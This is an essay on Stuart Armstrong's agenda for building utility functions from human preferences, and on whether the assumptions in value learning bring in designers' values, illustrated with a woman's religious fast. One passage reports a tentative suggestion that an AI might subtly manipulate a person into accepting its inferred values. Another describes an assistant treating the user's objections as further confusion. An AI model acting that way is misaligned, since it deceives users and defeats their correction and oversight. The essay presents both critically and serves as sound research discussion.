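The observer also has to know what the person's mental models are about. If the person thinks "I wish I were rich", some brain activity must stand for "I" and some for "rich". Under Armstrong's test, activity stands for wealth if an observer can use it to predict how much money is around. The same activity would pass the test for many other things, because wealth usually comes with large houses, security and other people's respect. He calls the concepts that normally accompany a given concept its web of connotations. In everyday life it hardly matters which of them a thought refers to, since they occur together.

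It does matter in unfamiliar circumstances. Someone who wants "natural" food may one day live where nothing on sale is natural in any ordinary sense. Armstrong suggests falling back on the word's connotations, which include "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting". This assumes that she cares about those associated qualities. That may be right for most shoppers, but someone who wants food that nobody designed would not accept a clean, healthy, traditional-looking product from a laboratory. Armstrong allows for such people, noting that selective breeding would satisfy some versions of the wish to avoid genetic modification and not others, depending on the reason for the wish.

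### Questions that barely disturb her

A person thinks about very few of her preferences at any given moment. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong notes that he isn't thinking about politics or his taste in music while he explains an idea, though a question would bring either to mind at once. He therefore uses one-step hypotheticals to cover the missing preferences. These are short prompts, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television, that would make the person imagine a situation and judge it, if only silently.

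The system estimates how she would react to each question if it were the first of its kind she had faced in, say, a week. It does not actually ask her, because thousands of real questions would change her. For the same reason, Armstrong discards judgments that she would make only in abnormal conditions. Someone could use drugs or brain surgery to get her to endorse almost anything.

Short prompts can still influence the answer. Suppose the woman has never thought about liposuction. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, a description that begins "lazy people can cheat by..." turns her against it, while one that begins "efficient people can optimise by..." wins her over. A reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them, and Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. He expects the answers to conflict more than answers to everyday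 questions do, but thinks the pattern of conflicts is still informative.

*Simple and composite partial preferences* also distinguishes simple reactions from composite ones, using a choice between a human life and a sacred relic. One person might feel at once that no object with only sentimental value is worth a life, and another that something millions have worshipped is worth a life, or even ten. Each reaction is a simple partial preference because it rests on a single comparison in a single mental model. Someone who reasons through several such considerations has a composite partial preference, and the system should record the separate considerations.

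This approach assumes that a person's quick, undisturbed reactions are her own and that views she would reach after a long conversation may not be. This protects her from a persuasive machine. But it also means that if a nurse began to wonder about carpentry last week, her utility function is based on her reactions this month, not on what she would conclude after two years of evening classes. Armstrong's earlier scheme also accounted for futures in which a person develops her views "naturally", but he admitted that he had not yet defined which futures those are.

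### Weighing bacon against slimness

The system next groups similar comparisons and extends them. For example, it might extend a woman's fear of one dark alley to a dislike of violence and theft in every possible world. Any such extension assumes which features of the alley mattered to her. The system then weights each preference by how strongly she holds it. Armstrong adds the designer's own caution by lowering the weight of preferences about extreme situations, even when she feels certain about them. Finally, the system adds up the weighted preferences to form one utility function.

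Armstrong gives the example of a woman who likes bacon and wants to be slim. She sometimes eats it, but she is sad when she gains weight, is ashamed of her lack of discipline, and tends to take precautions against temptation. Given suitable normative assumptions, both preferences deserve some weight. Suppose bacon gets a weight of 0.6 and slimness 0.5. If she must either always eat bacon or never eat it, the combined utility function favours always eating it.

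Now suppose she also wishes she cared more about her figure. This is a meta-preference, and Armstrong lets meta-preferences change the weights of the preferences below them. If hers multiplies slimness by 1.5, slimness rises to 0.75 and she should give up bacon. (His own formula adds to a weight instead of multiplying it, but adding 0.25 would do the same here.)

So far, going without bacon has counted as full marks for slimness. A designer could instead reserve full marks for the slimmest a person can be. Giving up bacon might get the woman only halfway up that scale, which would halve slimness's contribution from 0.5 to 0.25. The meta-preference then raises it to 0.375, so eating bacon scores higher again, solely because the designer chose a different scale.

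The verdict is less fragile if she can compromise. Suppose that eating bacon only at weekends gives her 60 per cent of the pleasure and 70 per cent of the slimness. The totals are then:

| Weight on slimness | Always bacon | Never bacon | Weekends only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, before the meta-preference | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.71** |
| 0.75, after it | 0.60 | 0.75 | **0.89** |
| 0.375, on the other scale | 0.60 | 0.38 | **0.62** |

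Weekend bacon ranks first in every row, and would for any weight on slimness between about 0.34 and 1.2. Armstrong relies heavily on results like this. He argues that people's preferences are seldom exact opposites, so a sum of them will usually favour some compromise, and that a rich future will have room for most of what anyone wants. The argument works for the breakfast example but is weaker where a person has to choose one thing or the other, as with whether to have a child.

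### Choosing a scale

Armstrong accepts that there is no principled way to trade one preference off against another, and his toy models show how much the result can depend on the method. *Toy model piece #2* scales each preference so that its average value across all the options is 0 and its highest value is 1. Suppose a traveller has 101 possible destinations. She longs to see one of them, so that preference gives it 1 and the others −0.01. She also dreads one, so that preference gives it −100 and the others 1. If both preferences concern the same place, perhaps the city where she grew up, the dread far outweighs the longing. If each preference instead ran from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, the two would cancel exactly. Armstrong defends the first scale because the dread rules out only one destination, whereas the longing rules out a hundred.

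*Toy model piece #5* identifies a further defect in simple addition. Suppose each comparison adds half a point to the better option and takes half a point from the worse one. A woman prefers tea to coffee, and coffee to cocoa, juice and water. Tea scores 0.5 and coffee scores 1, so the sum ranks coffee first even though she prefers tea, only because coffee appears in more comparisons.

His replacement, which he calls energy minimising, treats each comparison as a spring that holds two options apart by a distance equal to the comparison's strength. The options are then given the values that strain the springs least. If all four comparisons have a strength of 1, tea scores one point above coffee, and coffee one point above the rest. This corrects the ranking, but it assumes that the strength of a feeling measures a distance in value, so that two mild preferences in a row add up to one strong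 one.

In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong says that ideally the system would copy the rate at which the person herself trades one thing for another, instead of using a scale chosen by the designer. Economists do this when they ask how many grapes someone would swap for potatoes. The approach might work for goods such as bacon. But the rate changes with how much of each thing she already has, so the system has to predict her trades in situations far from any she has known, and those predictions need assumptions too.

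Armstrong thinks preferences about what kind of person to be seem more fragile than preferences about the world, so by default he combines them with something close to a minimum instead of adding them. Suppose a woman wants to be both honest and loyal, and can score either 10 on honesty and 0 on loyalty, or 5 on both. Addition ranks these equally, but a minimum prefers the second because it keeps both traits. In *A theory of human values*, Armstrong calls such choices of method somewhat arbitrary. He compares them to giving an AI system four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and leaving it to design the rest of the racing car. A strong enough meta-preference can change the method, although he has to restrict preferences that refer to themselves.

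### Checking for disasters

Suppose the system extends someone's views on pain, autonomy and personal growth so badly that it concludes everyone should die. Armstrong's main safeguard is that the person also has a strong preference against killing everyone, which is included in the same sum. He also suggests outside checks, such as testing the procedure in complicated artificial worlds and letting a person inspect the final result.

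A result can fail this inspection only if the utility function leaves out something she cares about, since otherwise the inspector has no further standard to apply. Armstrong argues that this can happen because some concerns cannot be expressed as a comparison between two situations. A person may fear a world that looks perfect but is secretly terrible, without being able to say what would be wrong with it. His check therefore assumes that somebody's alarm at the outcome should count for more than the procedure that produced it.

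### Why Armstrong speaks of construction

Armstrong says that the system constructs a utility function rather than discovering one. Some philosophers believe there is a correct answer, but he thinks none of them has given a method for finding it, and that a system which assumed a correct answer existed would be dangerous. He also distrusts elegant ways of resolving conflicts between values. One is to seek reflective equilibrium, in which a person's preferences and her preferences about them all agree. He points out that someone who cares about nothing, or about one very simple thing, is already in that state. He would rather keep a person's values messy than lose something valuable. He aims for an adequate result, meaning one that is not disastrous by the person's current values and in which each strong value has a strong influence unless her other values oppose it.

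The resulting utility function therefore keeps her faults of character, such as bigotry or selfishness. Armstrong would remove the wish to harm others at a later stage, when combining different people's utility functions. However, the process does remove factual mistakes. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the system records that he wants happiness and respect. If he is wrong about what the relationship would bring, the system steers him away from it. Likewise, the process changes "trees can think, so we must protect them" to "if trees could think, we should protect them".

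Values cannot always be separated so neatly from beliefs. Armstrong imagines someone who believes that humans have souls and pigs do not, and therefore that it is fine to eat pigs but wrong to defile the human body with liposuction. If she learned that there are no souls, she might decide that the ability to think and suffer is what matters, and stop eating pork. She might instead decide that nothing can defile a body, and accept liposuction. Or she might keep both verdicts and call them traditional. Correcting her belief does not determine which of these values she keeps. Armstrong would have the system predict her response, and as with liposuction, that could depend on who tells her.

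### A theory or a list of patches

Armstrong expects people's statements, choices and regrets, which match in ordinary life, to diverge in the unusual circumstances that a powerful AI system could create. Simpler rules could then fail, such as trusting what people say except in courtrooms and politics, or trusting what they do except in cases of addiction. He compares this to forecasting in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature change together there, so any of them can serve as a measure of the weather. The first rainstorm breaks that pattern, and asking which measure is the real weather doesn't help.

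Rules for inferring preferences from behaviour need exceptions even in ordinary life. In 1919 some of the Chicago White Sox baseball team were trying to lose, so an observer who assumed they were playing to win would have misread them. A designer can add a rule for bribed athletes and keep adding rules until no more problems come to mind, but any remaining problems will be ones the designer can't foresee. A theory of preferences gives a reason for each exception. If preferences are comparisons in mental models, then a lie is a statement that departs from the speaker's model, and a system that uses this definition can recognise kinds of lying that nobody listed.

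This is a strong argument for having some theory, but a weaker one for this theory, which has accumulated special rules for extreme situations, identity and preferences about preferences. Armstrong writes in *A theory of human values* that his greatest fear is that he will end up adding patch after patch until he can't think of any more.

### Objections and replies

Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical side of AI safety, doubted that a system could extend partial preferences as Armstrong wants. Wei Dai values happy conscious experiences but cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical object contains a mind that is having one. More examples will not define what counts as such a mind. People try to work out such questions by doing philosophy, and nobody understands that process well enough to have a machine do it.

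Armstrong agreed that the machine learning of the time could not do the task, but replied that the difficulty lies in the earlier step of fixing what concepts refer to. He is right about where the difficulty lies, but his reply does not resolve it. Consciousness usually comes with faces, voices and warm bodies, and the hard cases are those where some of these are missing.

Wei Dai also objected that many people have terrible preferences about how to form their preferences, and that if there are moral truths, a system that follows each person's own rules could lock in errors permanently. Armstrong said that in those cases he would give the ordinary preferences more weight. He would also defer to anyone who produced compelling reasons for a particular moral theory, though he thinks this is unlikely.

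Steiner shares Armstrong's aim but concludes, more radically, that a human being is a cluster of atoms that has preferences only when somebody describes it in terms of wants and beliefs. On this view, the utility function is part of the machine's model of the person, not something inside the person. Once the designer has chosen the model and the learning method, there are no "actual preferences" to check the result against, and the task becomes to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong replied that this is one reason he talks of synthesising preferences rather than learning them. The two still differ in emphasis, since Armstrong looks for comparisons in the person's brain, while Steiner thinks that what counts as a comparison already depends on the model.

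In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner adds that the plan has too many parts designed by hand. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features that made sense to people, but much larger models with hardly any such features then did better. Most of the plan's difficulty may also lie in its first step, because a system that could extract a comparison along with the mental model behind it would already understand people very well. Later results give the objection to hand-designed parts some support. The language models that Liu and colleagues tested had no hand-built account of preferences, yet they ranked choices between sweets much as people do. But Steiner does not think that better prediction is enough. A woman who says she wants to stay healthy may be happy to replace her organs with machines, while one who wants to keep her present body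 would not be. A system that predicts both women from their biology could miss this difference until such machines are available.

Another reader admired the agenda but doubted that its result should be a utility function. Some things people want from a machine, such as letting them correct it, concern how it makes decisions rather than which world it brings about. Expressing these as a utility function takes several conversions, and each can introduce errors. Armstrong defends utility functions as stable and easy to carry from one situation to another. He also expects people to drift towards consistency anyway once they can alter their own minds, because those with inconsistent preferences lose things they value. He would rather start them from a good place than leave the change unguided. But someone who values moral growth may not want a stable answer. Armstrong concedes that this is hard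 to accommodate, and that programming her values to improve on a schedule would feel like cheating.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related point that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values have no common measure. A mother who is offered a job with longer hours may have no rate at which she would exchange time with her children for money. Armstrong's procedure will give her one, because he designed it always to reach an answer. If she strongly prefers not to put a price on her children, the procedure adds that to the sum too, but only as one more weighted preference.

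Armstrong estimated a 10 per cent chance, or slightly more, that this route could lead to a safe AI system, and a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches. He also argued that a crude approximation would avoid the worst outcomes. A system might otherwise abolish human company because company is sometimes painful, but anyone can predict that people would hate this, so a very intelligent system could too. One reader pointed out that the system's intelligence is no help if a separate, less intelligent program has already written its goals. Armstrong proposed giving the system the definition and letting it work out the approximation, but his argument then holds only if the definition is right.

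### From utility functions to concepts

Armstrong applied the whole procedure to an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning* (October 2019). The robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins, and has overlapping, slightly contradictory preferences about where each object should go. It dislikes seeing an egg move along the belt, but never compares an egg on the belt with one anywhere else. Armstrong's default rule treats eggs on the belt and eggs elsewhere as equally good on average, so an egg near the start of the belt gets a positive value. He calls the resulting values very odd. The robot happens to have a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which removes the odd values.

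The example shows that the steps fit together and how much they depend on outside input. Armstrong wrote the meta-preference that rescued the result, added the random variation in the robot's answers, and assumed that machine learning would recognise that variation as noise. The robot treats a purple, many-sided object, halfway between red and blue, as a cube because it associates cubes with sharp edges. A robot with other associations could treat the same object as an egg.

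By 2022, problems like the one posed by that purple object had become his main subject. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes work at the company Aligned AI on how to extend a concept when the circumstances that gave it meaning no longer hold. Suppose a system learns from pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad", and later becomes able to change the writing. The goal of producing smiles and the goal of producing the word "happy" fit its training equally well. The system should detect that the two goals now differ and propose both as candidates instead of settling on one.

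This requires much less than a complete utility function, but it still requires a normative assumption. Armstrong notes that seeing exactly two candidates in those pictures is a human judgment about which features matter. A picture of one zero above another has hundreds of features, including every curve of each digit, and any of them could be used to sort it. More unlabelled pictures can show which features vary separately, but not which ones people care about.

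He still denies that human value has a true essence for the system to find, and concludes that no theory guarantees success or failure. One of his favourite precedents is the American declaration that all men are created equal. Its drafters did not mean it as an argument for votes for women, but later generations extended it that way. He regards this as a success, though someone who held the drafters' original values might not have agreed.

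## Whether the assumptions bring in the designer's values

Each of these assumptions requires somebody to make a decision. Bernheim and Rangel have to say which choices are suspect, and Armstrong has to choose a scale for bacon and slimness. A critic can therefore complain that a system built in this way does not simply learn people's values, because it also contains its designer's. The complaint can be put as an argument:

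1. No observation favours one normative assumption over a rival that fits the same behaviour.
2. Choosing between them therefore takes a judgment about what people value or what counts as an error.
3. The designer makes that judgment.
4. So the inferred values are partly the designer's.

### A fast that ends in illness

Suppose a woman vows every spring to eat nothing for nine days, as an offering to her god. One year she eats a bowl of rice on the sixth night and resumes the fast in the morning. On the eighth day she collapses, but she still refuses food until the nine days are over. The next spring she makes the same vow.

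Two designers each build an assistant for her from this record. One assumes that the vow expresses what she values. The other assumes that nobody values making themselves ill, so the fast must result from a bias.

| What she does | If the fast is a commitment | If the fast is a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the vow again | She knows the cost and accepts it | She gives in to social pressure and forgets how ill she was |
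| Eats rice on the sixth night | Hunger makes her lapse | She briefly does what she wants |
| Resumes in the morning | She returns to her aim | She can't bear to waste the days she has already endured |
| Refuses food after collapsing | She keeps her word | Starvation has clouded her judgment |
| **What the assistant should do** | **Keep food out of sight** | **Offer her food and discourage the next vow** |

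The two designers infer opposite preferences between finishing the fast and eating. Observing the same behaviour for ten more springs would not show which designer is right, because each can explain all of it. Neither account is absurd, so ruling out the degenerate pairs does not eliminate either one.

The assumptions from earlier sections also lead to different conclusions about her. Trusting choices made away from temptation supports the fast. If she is ashamed of her hunger, her wishes about her own desires support it too. Beck's commonplace assumption that health is usually good for people supports the rice. Her regrets could support either designer, depending on whether she regrets the rice or the collapse more.

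### Whether structure can replace judgment

The first premise is hard to deny. If the woman were asked what she wants, her answer would be more behaviour for both designers to explain, and if her brain were scanned, somebody would have to label its parts.

The second premise is easier to dispute, because some assumptions seem to concern only how people make decisions. Noisy rationality, for instance, rules out the sign-flipped version of each designer's account without assuming anything about religion.

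*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends a richer assumption of this kind, called resource rationality, which explains apparent mistakes as the sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. A designer can then predict which errors to expect without a list of biases. The paper suggests that resource rationality may also avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it is a different requirement from simplicity.

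However, the approach also gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation. That favours a vow the woman renews every year over her decision to eat a bowl of rice at midnight. The paper presents this as part of the approach's normative appeal, so the assumption isn't purely structural.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that all such corrections to people's preferences depend on outside judgments, such as what counts as full information. Even deciding what to ask requires a theory of value, because an interviewer could ask someone to make infinitely many comparisons. To find out whether a person values integrity, the interviewer might ask about telling an unkind truth or keeping a promise under pressure, but would have to know what integrity is to think of those questions. An interviewer who had never heard of religious offerings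 might ask the woman only about hunger and health.

A rule that looks like quality control can also change which values a system learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of much the same request. Ignoring such a person seems reasonable, but people who were more consistent than average also rated requests about 13 points more harmful. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests.

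This does not prove that the consistent raters were right. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce better reward functions. They also point out that a consistency check can't detect people who reliably interpret a word such as "helpful" differently from everyone else.

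The second premise is therefore too strong for assumptions that only exclude absurd accounts, but it seems right for those that settle disputed cases. An assumption that has no bearing on whether vows matter more than meals gives no reason to favour one designer over the other.

### Who makes the judgment

A designer might answer the third premise by saying that nearly everyone shares the judgment. This reply works for anchoring, which almost nobody regards as a value, but not for the fast, because judgments of error differ between cultures. The woman's neighbours may admire her for the fast that alarms a doctor. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that even moral philosophers, moral psychologists, legal scholars and medical ethicists would not currently all agree on any list of values. A designer who appeals to a consensus therefore has to decide whose consensus to use.

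The designer could instead leave the judgment to the woman. If she says the fast is her own choice and the rice was weakness, the designer needs no opinion about fasting. But the designer still has to decide that what she says calmly in March counts for more than what she says on the sixth night, when she may be begging for food.

Armstrong says designers should either let a person's own views about how to combine her preferences change the procedure, or be aware that they are overriding those views. He thinks overriding them may be inevitable, since most people have not thought deeply about the matter. One example is the lower weight his procedure gives to preferences about extreme situations, which would probably include fasting to the point of collapse.

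Values can also enter a system without anyone making a judgment about them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) studied ten reward models, programs that learn from people's comparisons how to score AI responses. Those built on the Llama language models favoured what psychologists call agency, which includes achievement and independence, while those built on the Gemma models favoured communion, which includes closeness to other people. The difference remained even when the reward models were trained on the same comparisons in the same way.

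Strictly speaking, this is a counterexample to the third premise, since the differences came from the underlying language models and not from a judgment about values. But it doesn't help the designer much, because the people who supplied the comparisons didn't choose these values either, and a developer who picks Llama because it is cheap or convenient will still get them.

### Whether the conclusion follows

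The conclusion also needs rewording, because judging what someone else values is different from valuing it oneself. An atheist who thinks fasting is pointless can still conclude that it matters enormously to this woman. Her assistant would then reflect the atheist's understanding of her rather than the atheist's opinion of fasting.

The distinction is less clear for the other designer, because someone who believes that nobody could value an offering above their health probably also thinks that health matters more. It is more accurate to say that the inferred values depend partly on the designer's view of what a person can sensibly care about.

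One response is that every measurement depends on a choice of convention. Everest is the highest mountain above sea level, but Mauna Kea is taller from base to summit, so geographers have to choose where to measure from. That choice is not usually seen as imposing their values. Researchers who study values accept that they need conventions too. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of the values expressed in conversations with the AI assistant Claude, says that deciding what counted as expressing a value required judgement. The study also used Claude to identify the values, and warns that this may have made helpfulness easier to find.

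The critic can answer that an atlas can list both heights, and readers can use whichever they need. The woman's assistant has to either offer her food or keep it out of sight, so it can't act on both accounts of her. A convention that decides how a machine treats someone needs more justification than one for describing a mountain.

A moral realist, who believes that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, can respond differently. If serious illness is in fact worse for this woman than a broken vow, then the designer who treats the fast as a bias is right. The realist can argue that the designer has not imposed a value on her, just as we don't usually say that a doctor who reads an X-ray correctly has imposed a view on the patient.

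This is most convincing when the mistake is about ordinary facts. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes someone who smokes only because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI system should help him smoke. If the woman believed that nine days without food could not hurt her, correcting her would not require a view about offerings. But she collapsed last year and made the vow again, so she probably knows the risk.

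Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, defend something close to the realist's position. They want AI systems to meet objective standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, even where people's preferences conflict with those standards. For instance, they would judge medical advice by how patients fare, not by whether patients like it. But they accept that someone has to choose which results count, and that people can legitimately disagree about this. Their standards would require the assistant to be truthful about the danger, but would not settle whether the woman's health or her completed offering matters more.

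Even if there are moral facts, designers may be wrong about them. Many people in Huckleberry Finn's town would have been confident that returning Jim to slavery was right. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, adds that great confidence in one moral theory would not end disagreement, because other people would still hold different beliefs. *Against Coercion* argues that an objective list of values would be good news, but that we can't simply rely on one, especially when power is unequal. Even if the designer is right, the fourth step still holds, because the values came partly from the designer's judgment.

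### Choosing, favouring and hiding

The charge that the assumptions bring in the designer's values combines three complaints that don't all deserve the same response: that the designer chose a method, favoured particular values, and hid the choice.

Choosing a method can't be a fault in itself, because nobody can interpret another person without one. The woman's closest friend, for example, also has to decide how much weight to give the rice.

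Favouring particular values is more serious, and we can look for it by comparing the designer's judgements of similar cases. Suppose the designer who treats the fast as a bias also calls a runner dedicated for training through stress fractures every year. The assumption that nobody values harming themselves can't explain both judgements. Unless the designer can name a relevant difference between the two people, the designer probably respects running more than religion.

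A designer could pass this test by calling both of them biased, but would then consistently favour health over everything else. The test also assumes that the designer knows which cases to compare. Removing inconsistent raters can favour strict ratings of harm even if nobody intends it to.

Hiding the choice is the easiest of the three to avoid, but there is evidence that researchers often don't explain their choice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. It found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82 per cent used preferences as a substitute for values, and 91 per cent did not identify a specific group whose values the system should follow.

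These figures are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed about 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values. The papers also date from 2016 to 2024 and all cite at least one of four well-known works on training AI systems with human feedback, so they may not be typical of research on inferring values. Leaving out a definition isn't necessarily an attempt to conceal an assumption, but readers can't challenge one they don't know about.

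Some researchers have been open about their choices. Smart and colleagues quote a 2022 paper in which Ouyang and others at OpenAI said they had aligned their model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

### Possible safeguards

Edelman and colleagues recommend acknowledging openly that methods for learning preferences depend on a view of what is worth caring about. The woman's assistant could come with a notice that it treats vows as better evidence than lapses. She could then object or choose another assistant, if there is one. But designers can disclose only the assumptions they have noticed. A developer who had not compared Llama with Gemma, for example, would not know to mention agency or communion.

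An assistant could act only where all acceptable assumptions agree. Both designers could accept one that keeps water within the woman's reach, tells her the truth about the risks and arranges for a nurse to visit. This avoids many of the worst mistakes, but each additional assumption can only reduce the number of actions they all support. If each one independently supported 90 per cent of possible actions, two would agree in supporting 81 per cent and ten only 35 per cent. Real assumptions overlap more than this, but somebody still has to decide which ones are acceptable. Doing nothing when the assumptions disagree isn't neutral, because the woman will go on starving.

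A designer could let the woman correct the assistant when it misunderstands her. This helps little if the assistant interprets her objections using the assumption she is objecting to. On the eighth day, an assistant that treats the fast as a bias would take her refusal of food as further evidence of confusion. The assistant would therefore have to obey some of her objections whatever it infers. She could decide in advance which ones, but giving her earlier decisions priority would adopt the assumption of the designer who sides with the vow.

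A system might also try to talk her out of objecting. Armstrong has tentatively suggested that if designers were confident that a set of inferred values was fairly safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate a person into accepting it. One reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less and rebel more. Manipulation would also make the safeguard useless, because her agreement would no longer be evidence that the system had understood her.

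**Decide the assumptions collectively.** Gabriel describes three ways of finding principles that people with different values could accept:

- Look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people already support for different reasons. Human rights are his main example. For the fast, though, the right to practise a religion and the right to health may point in different directions.
- Ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would be or which moral views they would hold. Someone who might turn out to be either the devotee or her worried daughter could favour allowing the fast until her life was in danger.
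- Combine people's views through voting and public discussion. This gives everyone a say, but people who never fast could easily outvote those who do.

Requiring unanimity would protect the devotee from being outvoted, but people might never agree on anything. Each of these methods moves the judgment from one designer to a larger group. This is fairer and may correct individual prejudices, but strangers could still decide which of the woman's actions are mistakes.

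### Agreeing on a role instead

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more fundamental change, which is to align an AI system with norms for its social role. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on these norms. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow the rules of the road. They argue that a single system built to satisfy everyone's combined preferences would probably lead to a "tyranny of creator values".

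For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest starting from the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't presume to know exactly what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and refuses to help her harm others.

They think much existing training already works this way. People who rate AI responses usually judge how well a response follows instructions or how harmless it is, rather than saying what they want for themselves. On this view, their ratings are evidence about the standards for a good assistant, and treating them as a record of anyone's reward function is a mistake.

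An assistant of this kind could help the devotee without first deciding whether she values the fast. Before she began, it could remind her what happened last year and ask what it should do if she collapsed. The norms might also require it to call a doctor if her life were in danger, whatever she had said.

But the assistant would still have to infer each user's preferences, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept. If the woman asks for rice on the sixth night, a good assistant respects her values, but somebody has to decide whether that means bringing the rice or reminding her of the vow.

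The negotiation raises similar questions. Where people have not reached an agreement, the proposal allows a system to follow norms that they would accept, and predicting those norms requires assumptions about what people want and how they reason. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops the idea with approximations to such an agreement that use fewer resources, and presents this as a way to stop one party from imposing its view on others. But it mentions several possible targets for the approximation, including the solution that nobody could reasonably reject and the one with the greatest total benefit. These could treat a lone devotee quite differently, so choosing between them is another value judgment.

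Kazeev and Phan object that if the people negotiating have bad values, the procedure may endorse those values. The woman's neighbours might all agree, for example, that an assistant should hide food from anyone who has made a vow, including people who have changed their minds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask for more than agreement, favouring norms that designers can justify to each person affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This would probably protect someone who had changed her mind, but it depends on what counts as reasonable, which people may also dispute.

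A reader of an earlier version of the proposal worried instead that human rules work only because the people who follow them have human habits and morals. The same rules might fail in a society of octopuses, and perhaps also among AI systems. Zhi-Xuan replied that in the near to medium term, AI systems will mostly help people with existing tasks, so existing norms or extensions of them should be enough. That reply will become less convincing as AI systems do more of the work on their own.

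The proposal's main advantage is that people can agree on how to treat the woman without agreeing about the fast. Similarly, a hospital doctor who thinks a patient is foolish to refuse treatment will normally respect the refusal if the patient is capable of making the decision. But on the eighth day of the fast, somebody would still have to judge whether the woman was capable of making her own decision.
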